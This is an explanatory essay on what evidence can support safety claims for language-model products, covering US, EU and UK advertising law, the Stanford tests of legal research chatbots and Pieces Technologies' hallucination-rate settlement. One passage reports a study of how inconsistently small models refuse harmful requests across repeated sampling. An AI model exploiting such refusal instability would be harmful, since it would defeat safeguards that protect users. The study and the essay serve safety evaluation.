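# What safety claims about a language model product can be substantiated

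## What a safety claim is and the rule that it needs prior evidence

A language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies build products on these models, including chatbots, legal research services, note-taking software for doctors and talking toys. Advertising for these products often contains safety claims, which are express or implied statements that the product avoids or limits some harm. Examples include "never invents a source" and "safe for children".

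US law requires a company to hold evidence for an objective claim before it publishes the claim, and the EU and the UK have related rules. Lawyers call that evidence substantiation. Regulators developed the rules decades ago while regulating claims about mouthwash, television antennas and diet products. The rules are harder to apply to language models, partly because the output varies from one run to the next and partly because several companies usually control different parts of one product.

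### Why the same question can get different answers

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, follow a single step in a toy customer-service system. The customer's message is "refund order please", and the system can continue in four ways: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The model computes a score for each option, here 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

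$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the "temperature", an adjustable setting. At $T = 1$ the four probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 percent. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A real vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. One unlikely pick early in a reply can change the rest of it.

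The 1.9 percent probability of the denial is what matters most for a safety claim. A tester who sends the request ten times has about an 82 percent chance of never seeing the denial, but if a million customers each sent it once, roughly 19,000 would. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the probability to about 0.1 percent and raising the temperature to 2 increases it to 7.9 percent, but no temperature above zero eliminates it.

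A company can switch off the random draw and always take the highest-scoring token. In principle, the same input then gives the same output, but small differences remain, mainly because servers process requests in batches and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. Engineers can remove these differences too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work by Thinking Machines Lab in which a small model gave identical output 1,000 times in a row, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5 percent. Repeatability helps with debugging more than with safety, since a product can give the same wrong answer every time. Hydari and Iqbal also point out that fixing the random numbers does not stop a web page or database row the product uses from changing.

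Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this variation affects safety behaviour. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each at different temperatures and random seeds, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one kind of label. With random sampling turned off, 5 to 12 percent still did, though inconsistent labelling explained some of these cases. The percentages probably do not transfer to commercial products, because the models were small and the instability varied by topic. It was worst for requests for copyrighted text, while the 15 requests about self-harm got nearly uniform treatment. Still, a test that tries each request only once can clearly miss unsafe replies.

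Customers' requests also vary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible sequences of 20 tokens. Hydari and Iqbal give that figure for replies, but it applies equally to requests, so a company can test only a sample. Ideally it would sample from the deployment distribution, the mix of requests the product receives in real use, but nobody knows that mix before launch.

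### Who controls which part

A finished product contains more than a model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) uses the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organisation, the model provider, trains the model, and another may host it. The company that builds the chatbot writes standing instructions (the "system prompt"), such as "discuss only orders" and "never promise a refund", which the model receives with each customer message. Filters check the text going in or coming out and block some of it. A retrieval system looks up documents such as the refund policy and adds them to the input. The interface is the part customers see, including any warnings or age checks.

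A wrapper company sells a product built on another company's model. It typically controls the instructions, retrieval and interface. Filters can come from either company, and *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) counts them as part of the model unless the model's creator obtained them elsewhere. The customer controls the message and, in some products, the choice of model.

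A change in any of these layers can invalidate a safety claim. Last month's test results may no longer describe the product if the model provider updates the model or someone adds a careless line to the instructions. The wrapper company may see little beyond the model's inputs and outputs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no actor in the chain has a complete picture of the system: users know best what they will do with it, but may be unaware of failures already found by people earlier in the chain. So the company making a safety claim is often not the one with the most evidence about the model.

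### Kinds of claim

Safety claims differ a good deal in what they commit the company to.

| Kind of claim | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | "Never invents a source" | The failure happens in no conversation at all |
| Rate | "Fewer than one serious error in 10,000 answers" | The failure is rarer than the stated number in real use |
| Comparative | "As good as a lawyer" | The product matches lawyers on the same work |
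| Process | "Tested by experts" | Qualified people ran a real test, and it went well |
| General | "Safe" | Whatever reasonable customers take the word to mean |

One counterexample refutes an absolute claim, and no number of clean tests can prove one if the output is drawn at random. An exception is a claim that ordinary code can enforce, such as "never sends links," since code can strip every web link from a reply. "Never gives bad advice" can't be proved that way. Process claims are less modest than they look, because customers take them to mean more than that a test took place. In *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices most advertising, discuss a sports drink with a "clinically tested ingredient." They think the phrase implies that the tests proved a benefit and that the drink as a whole delivers it.

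That is an implied claim, meaning one that reasonable customers infer from an advertisement that doesn't state it. The FTC's advice page for businesses gives a plainer example, in which an advertisement saying that a mouthwash "kills the germs that cause colds" implies that it prevents colds. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC judges an advertisement by the impression the whole of it makes on a reasonable member of its audience, so it judges one aimed at children by how a reasonable child would understand it. If reasonable people read the advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Small print seldom corrects a headline it contradicts. By that logic, a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would do little to correct a headline saying that the product makes none.

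The rule does not cover puffery, which is praise that nobody could check, such as "the friendliest assistant on the internet". The FTC generally does not pursue puffery if ordinary customers do not take it seriously. But a seller who had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" lost with a puffery defense, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* suggests that vague promises of "productivity" may count as puffery. "Safe" is much less likely to qualify, because the FTC treats safety information as important to a customer's choice and a company would struggle to argue that nobody took the word seriously.

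### The US rule: evidence first

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but does not mention substantiation. The FTC's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation explains how the requirement follows from that ban. A company that makes an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for it, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none. Publishing the claim without a reasonable basis is therefore deceptive, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

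The FTC can therefore bring two different charges. It can allege that a claim is false, in which case evidence from any date is relevant. It can also allege that the claim lacked substantiation, which depends on the evidence the company had when it published the claim.

How much evidence is enough depends partly on the wording. An advertisement that says "tests prove" or "studies show" needs at least the support it advertises. Where the advertisement neither states nor implies a level of support, and nothing else shows what customers expect, the standard is a "reasonable basis", which the FTC determines from six factors. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Claims Must Be Substantiated* traces them to a 1972 case involving Pfizer:

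- what kind of claim it is
- what kind of product it describes
- how much harm follows if the claim is false
- how much customers gain if it is true
- how expensive the evidence would be to produce
- how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable

This test weighs costs and benefits and sets no fixed threshold. For most health and safety claims, though, the FTC expects a more definite standard of "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The staff's health guidance, which is not binding law, defines this as tests or studies that experts in the relevant field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods generally accepted in the profession as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality and quantity when considered with everything else known on the question. For health benefits, that generally means randomised controlled trials in humans. Language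 model testing arguably has no method with the same standing, so the "generally accepted" requirement is hard to apply. Letters from satisfied customers are usually not enough, and a money-back guarantee is no substitute for proof.

Davis Wright Tremaine gives food companies two further points that matter more for chatbots than for food. A test of one ingredient does not support a claim about the whole product, and a chatbot's model is like an ingredient. The evidence must also keep supporting the claim for as long as the advertisement runs, which is hard to ensure if a supplier keeps changing the model.

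The FTC may choose to consider evidence that a company gathers after publishing a claim, but only for limited purposes and not as a substitute for evidence the company should have had beforehand. Later evidence may persuade the agency not to bring a case, because suing over a claim that has proved true is often a poor use of resources. It may also show that an apparent gap in the earlier evidence had no practical importance, or lead to a narrower order against a company that has already lost.

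### The factors applied to an invented chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain launches a chatbot with the line "Safely checks your medicines for dangerous combinations". The claim is objective. Customers have no good way to check it themselves, and the product concerns health, both of which are reasons for the FTC's staff to demand more evidence. If the claim is false, someone may take two drugs that interact badly, perhaps after deciding not to ring a pharmacist.

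A truthful version of the claim would be useful, and the FTC does not want the cost of proof to keep useful information from customers. But proof here looks fairly cheap. Reference works already list known interactions, so the company could pick a few thousand pairs of medicines, some harmless and some not, and write questions as customers would, including misspelled brand names. It would ask each question several times, because the model's answers vary randomly, and pay pharmacists to mark them. This would take perhaps a few months, far less than the ten-year nutrition trial that FTC staff give as an example of research too difficult to require. Pharmacists are the relevant experts, and they would presumably expect at least this much testing, with missed severe interactions counted separately from false alarms.

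The implied claim is harder to support. A customer who names two medicines and gets no warning will assume they are safe to take together. The company therefore needs evidence about the interactions the chatbot misses. Checking that its warnings are correct would not provide that evidence, and neither would the underlying model's high score on a medical exam, which tests the model rather than the chatbot built on it. If the company ran the full study only after launch, it would have broken the rule at launch even if the chatbot later passed, though the FTC might well take no action.

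### The EU and UK rules

The EU's main law on misleading consumer advertising, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), prohibits practices that deceive the average consumer about, among other things, a product's risks or the results of tests on it. It allows exaggeration that nobody would take literally. Article 12 requires member states to let their courts or authorities demand evidence for a factual claim during proceedings and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient, but the directive does not expressly require a trader to hold that evidence when the claim is published. National law otherwise governs the burden of proof. On the directive's text alone, a company that tested its chatbot only after launch could therefore still defend a true claim, whereas in the US a charge that it lacked substantiation would still stand. The European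 Commission has included the directive in its current review of consumer law on digital fairness.

The UK has a rule of each type. Section 195 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* resembles Article 12. After the Competition and Markets Authority sends a company a provisional notice and the company contests it, the authority may require evidence for a factual claim and may find the claim inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. According to a briefing by the law firm Hill Dickinson (2025), the main consumer provisions took effect on 6 April 2025, and the authority can now impose penalties without going to court.

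The advertising code that the ASA applies is closer to the American rule. Rule 3.7 requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they submit an advertisement for publication. The ASA's *AI as a marketing term* also covers wrapper companies. A marketer whose AI product does not work as promised cannot simply blame a third-party developer, or say that it does not understand the technology or know how to test it.

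## Legal research tools sold as hallucination-free: testing an absolute claim

Lawyers in the United States do much of their research in two commercial databases, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. In late 2023 both companies added chatbots that answer legal questions in prose and cite cases. Lawyers had reason to be wary, because earlier that year a judge in Manhattan had sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the episode. Such inventions are usually called "hallucinations", and the vendors told lawyers that they had dealt with the problem.

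### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis launched its chatbot, Lexis+ AI, with a promise of "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023). In a later post, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, company vice president Wellen raised this to "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but added that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

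Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in August 2023, wrote that its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate,'" because controls required it to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". Thomson Reuters wrote, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". One of its executives said more cautiously that the technology reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) collected these statements and found that none of the companies had provided clear evidence for them.

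All three companies relied on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and the model answers from them. This plausibly reduces errors, but the search can still return the wrong documents, and the model can misread what it is given.

The companies also used "hallucination" to mean different things. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another meant any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. A lawyer reading the advertisements could not tell which errors the promise covered.

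### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later pick the ones the products failed. Of these, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, 70 concerned law that varies by place or had recently changed, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question into the three products by hand and also put it to GPT-4, which had no legal database.

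"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. That answer would count as hallucinated because the case does not support it, even though the answer is true and the case is real. The same answer with no citation would count as incomplete, as would a refusal. Only answers that were both correct and properly sourced counted as accurate.

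Three people graded the answers. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 of them and reached the same verdict on 85.4 percent. The results date from March to May 2024:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

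GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three. Westlaw's high rate may be partly due to its longer answers, since one false statement was enough to fail an answer. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's chatbot cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed the US Supreme Court, which is impossible on a question of federal law. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI produced a real case that a different judge had decided. That citation was hallucination-free under the narrowest reading of LexisNexis's promise, because the link led to a real document. Even this narrow promise may have been false, since Magesh and colleagues mention a report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases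 dated 2025 before that year began.

### The vendors' replies

Both companies disputed the results. In statements printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and repeated that its linked citations were hallucination-free. It said that citations without links were ones it had been unable to validate. Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had used Practical Law for a job it was not designed for. That was a fair point about the product, but the company had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw chatbot three times. After it granted access, the Westlaw chatbot produced twice as many hallucinated answers as Practical Law.

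In a second reply, Thomson Reuters said that the Westlaw chatbot was about 90 percent accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real-world questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suspected that the Stanford questions included types it rarely or never saw from customers. It also pointed to a notice on the product's home page about possible inaccuracies in the chatbot's answers.

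One counterexample disproves an absolute claim, however unusual the question, so the objection about question types does not support "we avoid hallucinations". The objection does matter to anyone who wants to know how often Westlaw's customers get a wrong answer, which Magesh and colleagues say their rates do not estimate. A figure of 90 percent does not support the absolute claim either, unless the remaining tenth contained no error that a lawyer would call a hallucination. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024), a guest post by Westlaw's head of product management, proposed talking about "errors" instead, because people often define a hallucination narrowly as a fabrication.

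### Later tests and current wording

LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the 2024 study outdated and the current products much better, and mocks people who still cite the study's figures against vendors. However, no later test is a clean repeat of that study. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 US research questions to three specialist products and ChatGPT. All four scored between 78 and 81 percent for accuracy on the questions they answered, and all four beat a group of practising lawyers on the overall score, which also counted sources and presentation. Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis appears in the results. The rules let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore make the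 industry's products look better than they are.

A Stanford group tested both companies' tools again on a harder, narrower task. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked the vendors' survey tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the states. Westlaw's tool answered 58 percent correctly and Lexis+ AI 64 percent. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50 percent. On a subset of 24 questions, Lexis+ AI changed half its answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty. The scores probably understate both tools' accuracy slightly, because the official compilation used as the answer key had gaps. The paper also presents a rival tool that some of the researchers helped build.

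Strong models now rarely invent citations when they search a database. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, all 13 proprietary models invented citations at rates at or near zero when they had a search tool. Some smaller models that rarely or never used the tool still invented up to about a fifth or a quarter of their citations. Progress without legal databases has been less steady. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 drafting tasks. The best 2024 model produced fabricated or mismatched citations in 1.23 percent of cases, compared with 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025.

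Errors about real cases are harder to eliminate. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed a lawyer from *United States v. Farris* (2026) over two briefs prepared with AI. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026) identifies the software as Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to passages of the opinion reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court could not find some of the quotations in any relevant authority. The briefs also misdescribed two real decisions, and said that one of them had reversed a sentence increase that it had actually upheld.

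The vendors have changed their language. LexisNexis's post, at the same web address, is now called *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* and promises citations that are "verified and reliable", though LLRX found the old wording still online for the Australian market in May 2026. LexisNexis says on a page about citation integrity that its newer assistant, Protégé, "Reduces Hallucination Risk", and in an August 2025 post it tells users to trust only linked citations and to verify every one. Thomson Reuters now advertises "Fiduciary-Grade AI". That phrase appears in Ju's *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms* and is much harder to test than "does not make up facts".

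At least one customer took LexisNexis's old promise at face value, which is some evidence of how its audience understood it. LLRX describes a lawyer who defended faulty citations in a US case by quoting the company's "hallucination-free" paragraph to the court, and was fined $3,500. US law holds a seller responsible for any reasonable reading of an advertisement, so proof that the links worked might not have been enough to support the claim.

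### Why testing cannot establish "never"

Suppose a product gives a seriously wrong answer to one in 2,000 questions. A test of 202 questions, the size of the Stanford set, has about a 90 percent chance of finding no such errors. A larger test would probably catch this failure but miss a rarer one. A test that finds no failures can support a claim that they are rarer than some rate, the kind of claim Pieces Technologies made for its medical software, but it cannot support a claim that they never happen.

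There is also a reason in the mathematics of sampling. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, because an exponential is always positive. Rounding aside, every possible reply, including every false one, therefore has some chance of appearing.

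This argument is weak on its own. A false sentence of 12 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, would appear once in 10<sup>36</sup> attempts, and no customer would ever see it. The dangerous errors are those to which the model assigns a high probability. After the words "In *Robers*, the Supreme Court held that returned collateral", both "counts" and "does not count" are fluent continuations, and nothing in the formula makes the true one more probable.

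Three common settings change the picture in different ways.

**Truncated sampling** removes unlikely tokens before the random draw. One version, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold and sets the probability of the rest to zero. In the refund example from the previous section, a threshold of 95 percent would keep the three most likely options and make the wrongful denial impossible for that message. But a differently worded message could raise the denial's probability to 10 percent, and top-p would then keep it. Truncation removes improbable text whether it is true or false, so it offers little protection against plausible falsehoods.

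**Constrained output** restricts the form of a reply. As the model writes, software blocks every token that would break a given pattern, such as volume number, reporter abbreviation and page number. The resulting citation is well formed, but the case it cites may not exist. If the software instead allows only names from a fixed list of real cases, the model can only name a real case, though it can still choose the wrong one.

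Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw. If the servers' arithmetic is also fixed, a single test shows how the product responds to that exact input. A reworded question is a new input and needs its own test. Magesh and colleagues could not tell which settings the legal products used, and they warn that even the same query might produce different answers.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

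Several papers go further and argue that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. Their assumptions matter, because few of them describe a legal research product.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that a calibrated model that predicts text well will generate some falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors. A model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often such statements occur. For facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch, the share that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often a new document will contain a fact the model has never seen. A calibrated model must therefore assign about that much probability to unseen statements. It cannot tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that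 probability falls on falsehoods. If 5 percent of such facts appeared once, about 5 percent of what the model generates will be false.

The framework covers a narrow setting in which, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, the model writes without a prompt and a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. A legal chatbot, by contrast, answers questions using documents it has been given. Kalai and Vempala also point out that references to publications tend to appear more than once in training text, so their theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The same presumably holds for famous cases, though less so for obscure ones.

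Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the theory of computation to show that no model can correctly answer every question with a computable answer, meaning one that some program could work out. They list all possible models, pair each with a different question, and define the right answer to that question as something other than what the model gives, so every model is wrong at least once. The theorem does not show that errors are common, or that they must occur on a limited task such as checking whether a case is on a list. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that, with enough good training data, the questions a model gets wrong can come up so rarely that they hardly matter.

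Xu and colleagues count any departure from the right answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know", so their argument does not apply to a product that may decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. A system with a table of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would not be calibrated in the sense of the theorem, but customers do not need that kind of calibration. The paper attributes the persistence of hallucination partly to tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, which makes guessing the better strategy.

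So it is logically possible for some products to never hallucinate. But a useful legal chatbot answers open questions, and something has to decide when it should decline. If a language model makes that decision, the decision can be wrong too. Practical Law left 62 percent of the Stanford questions without a complete answer and still hallucinated on 17 percent.

### What ordinary software can guarantee

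Ordinary code can enforce some absolute claims from outside the model. Imagine a vendor that wants to promise "no citation to a non-existent case" and places a filter between the model and the customer:

1. The model writes a draft that the customer cannot see yet.
2. Code finds every case citation in the draft.
3. Code looks up each one in a database of court decisions and checks that the case name matches the volume and page.
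4. If any citation fails, or the database does not respond, the code withholds the draft.

The promise now holds whatever the model writes, because the filter works on any text. It would still hold with a new model, a higher temperature or a customer who tries to trick the chatbot. The vendor could support it with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification for every possible input. The specification would be short, requiring only that every citation in the displayed text match an entry in the database.

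The proof is only as good as that specification. If the code recognises "995 F.2d 348" but not "the Ninth Circuit's 1993 *Smith* decision", an invented case described in words can get through. The code must also check that the case name matches the citation. Liu and colleagues found a generated citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, a real page reference that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The database entries must also be genuine, since a fake case added to the database would pass.

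An incomplete database causes the opposite error. It lets no invented case through, but it blocks real ones, and a vendor may then loosen the filter when customers complain. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) checked the same 400 answers about Ukrainian law against a sparse and a fuller version of an index of cited statutes. With the sparse version, 15 to 21 percent of the citations looked invented, although all 54 distinct provisions it flagged were real. With the fuller version, the figure fell to between 0.1 and 1.1 percent. According to Hicks, the Free Law Project offers developers a lookup service with more than 18 million citations for American cases, but it checks only whether a case exists.

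Code can also check a few related claims. A program can compare each quotation with the text of the cited opinion, allowing for marked omissions. This comparison should have caught the quotations in *Farris* that could not be found. Checking whether a case is still good law is harder. Editors maintain lists of overruled decisions, but checking only the cited case against them can miss an error. Lexis+ AI, for example, once cited a valid case for its description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled.

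A program cannot currently guarantee that a cited case supports the point. Westlaw's answer about *Robers* would pass every step of the filter, since the case exists and the name is right. To reject it, a program would have to read the opinion, identify what the court decided and compare that with the chatbot's sentence. Nobody has defined "supports" precisely enough for a proof, and lawyers disagree about what cases stand for. Formal verification of the model would have the same problem. Researchers have proved properties of comparatively small neural networks, for example that slight changes to an image do not alter its label, but those properties could be stated mathematically.

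The vendor could have a second language model do the reading. Liu and colleagues tested such checkers on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real briefs into which they had inserted errors. The best checker, built on GPT-5 with access to legal search tools, caught 83.2 percent of misstated holdings and 52.8 percent of wrong page references. Judging by its overall scores, more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still make errors, so a vendor using such a checker could at most advertise how often misdescribed cases still reach the customer.

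## Pieces Technologies' rate of one severe error in 100,000: testing a numerical claim

A company that cannot claim its product never makes errors can instead claim a low error rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company, claimed a rate of one severe error in 100,000 for software that reads a hospital patient's electronic record and drafts a "working summary" of their condition and treatment. Doctors, nurses and case managers use the summaries when they hand patients over or plan a discharge, so one wrong diagnosis or dose could mislead several people.

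In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients within seven months. The company put its "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1 percent, or one in 1,000, and said it guaranteed its low rate by contract. Its chief executive said it was on track for less than one in a million. A line at the top of the announcement gave the rate as "<.001", which means less than one in 1,000, or less than one in 100,000 if mistaken for a percentage.

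The figures that later drew the attention of the Texas authorities were a hundred times lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001 percent and a "severe" one below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

### The Texas settlement

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the figures under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), called the advertised figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. It gave no alternative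 error rate.

The settlement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a set of promises to the state in which Pieces admitted no wrongdoing. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, when Pieces advertises a metric, it must either clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure. It must also tell customers about the products' known limitations and misuses that make errors more likely. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, adds that Pieces may not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, a requirement similar to the FTC's reasonable-basis rule. The promises last five years, and Pieces paid nothing.

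Pieces rejected the attorney general's account. In a statement quoted at length in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately and that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products. It said it had based the rate on a severity classification that it spent several years building because the industry had no common one.

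No court ruled on whether the rate was true. Neither side has publicly stated how many summaries were checked or how many severe errors were found, the two numbers that would help most to settle the question.

Smarter Technologies (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had bought Pieces. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution* reports that the company used Pieces' technology in a new product, SmarterNotes. The company's announcement describes SmarterNotes as "ensuring every note is accurate". Read literally, this is an absolute claim and is harder to support than the rate Texas objected to.

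### How many summaries someone would have to check

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all summaries contains a severe error, and that someone checks $n$ of them at random. Each summary is clean with probability $1-p$. If the summaries are independent, all $n$ are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of finding at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To claim a rate below $p$, a company needs a test that would very probably have found an error if the rate were $p$ or higher. By convention "very probably" means 95 percent, so $(1-p)^n$ must be at most 0.05. Solving for $n$ gives

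$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. If a test of $n$ summaries finds no errors, the same rule puts the upper confidence bound, meaning the highest error rate still compatible with the result, at about $3/n$.

Under the exact formula, supporting a rate below one in 100,000 requires about 299,600 summaries without a severe error. Pieces' weaker 2023 claim of one in 1,000 required only about 3,000, a hundredth as many. The chief executive's target of one in a million would require about 3 million.

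A company that finds a few errors can still support the claim if it checks more summaries:

| Severe errors found | Summaries needed for "below 1 in 100,000" at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299,600 |
| 1 | 474,400 |
| 2 | 629,600 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 1,696,000 |

The company has to choose its row before it starts checking. Suppose it plans to check 299,600 summaries, finds one error and then decides to continue to 474,400. A product with a true rate of exactly one in 100,000 now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

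A company can also fail the test when its claim is true. If the real rate were one in 200,000, half the rate Pieces advertised, a test of 299,600 summaries would still find at least one severe error about 78 percent of the time. The company would then need a larger test to support its claim.

By the time of the settlement, Pieces had announced that its product had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. Even one severe error per 100,000 would mean about 54 summaries with a severe error.

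### Reviewers who miss errors

These sample sizes assume that reviewers catch every severe error. If they catch only 80 percent, they record errors at a rate of $0.8p$, and the clean sample has to grow from 299,600 to about 374,500. If they catch half, it has to grow to about 599,100.

Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, in which a well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that speed, reviewing 299,600 summaries would take about 459,000 hours, or roughly 230 years of full-time work. A reviewer looking only for severe errors would be faster, but would still need more than 12 years at five minutes per summary.

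Clinicians may make few edits to AI-generated summaries because the summaries contain few errors, or because they trust polished text too much. Pieces' 2023 announcement quotes a hospital's chief medical officer, who took the low percentage of edits by clinicians as a sign of quality. But Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that in a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York, covering 100 admissions, trainee doctors edited a smaller share of AI-generated summaries than of physician-written ones. Senior doctors who then reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-generated ones.

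Software can do the first reading. Abridge, which sells AI note-taking tools to hospitals, built a detector for statements that the record does not support. HLTH (2025) reports that the detector caught 97 percent of these statements on Abridge's own benchmark of more than 10,000 clinical encounters, compared with 82 percent for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. If those percentages held for severe errors in summaries, the clean sample would need to be about 308,800 summaries with Abridge's detector or 365,300 with GPT-4o. False alarms are likely to be a bigger burden than this modest difference in sample size, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of summaries would produce about 3,000 false alarms in a sample that should contain at most about three severe errors.

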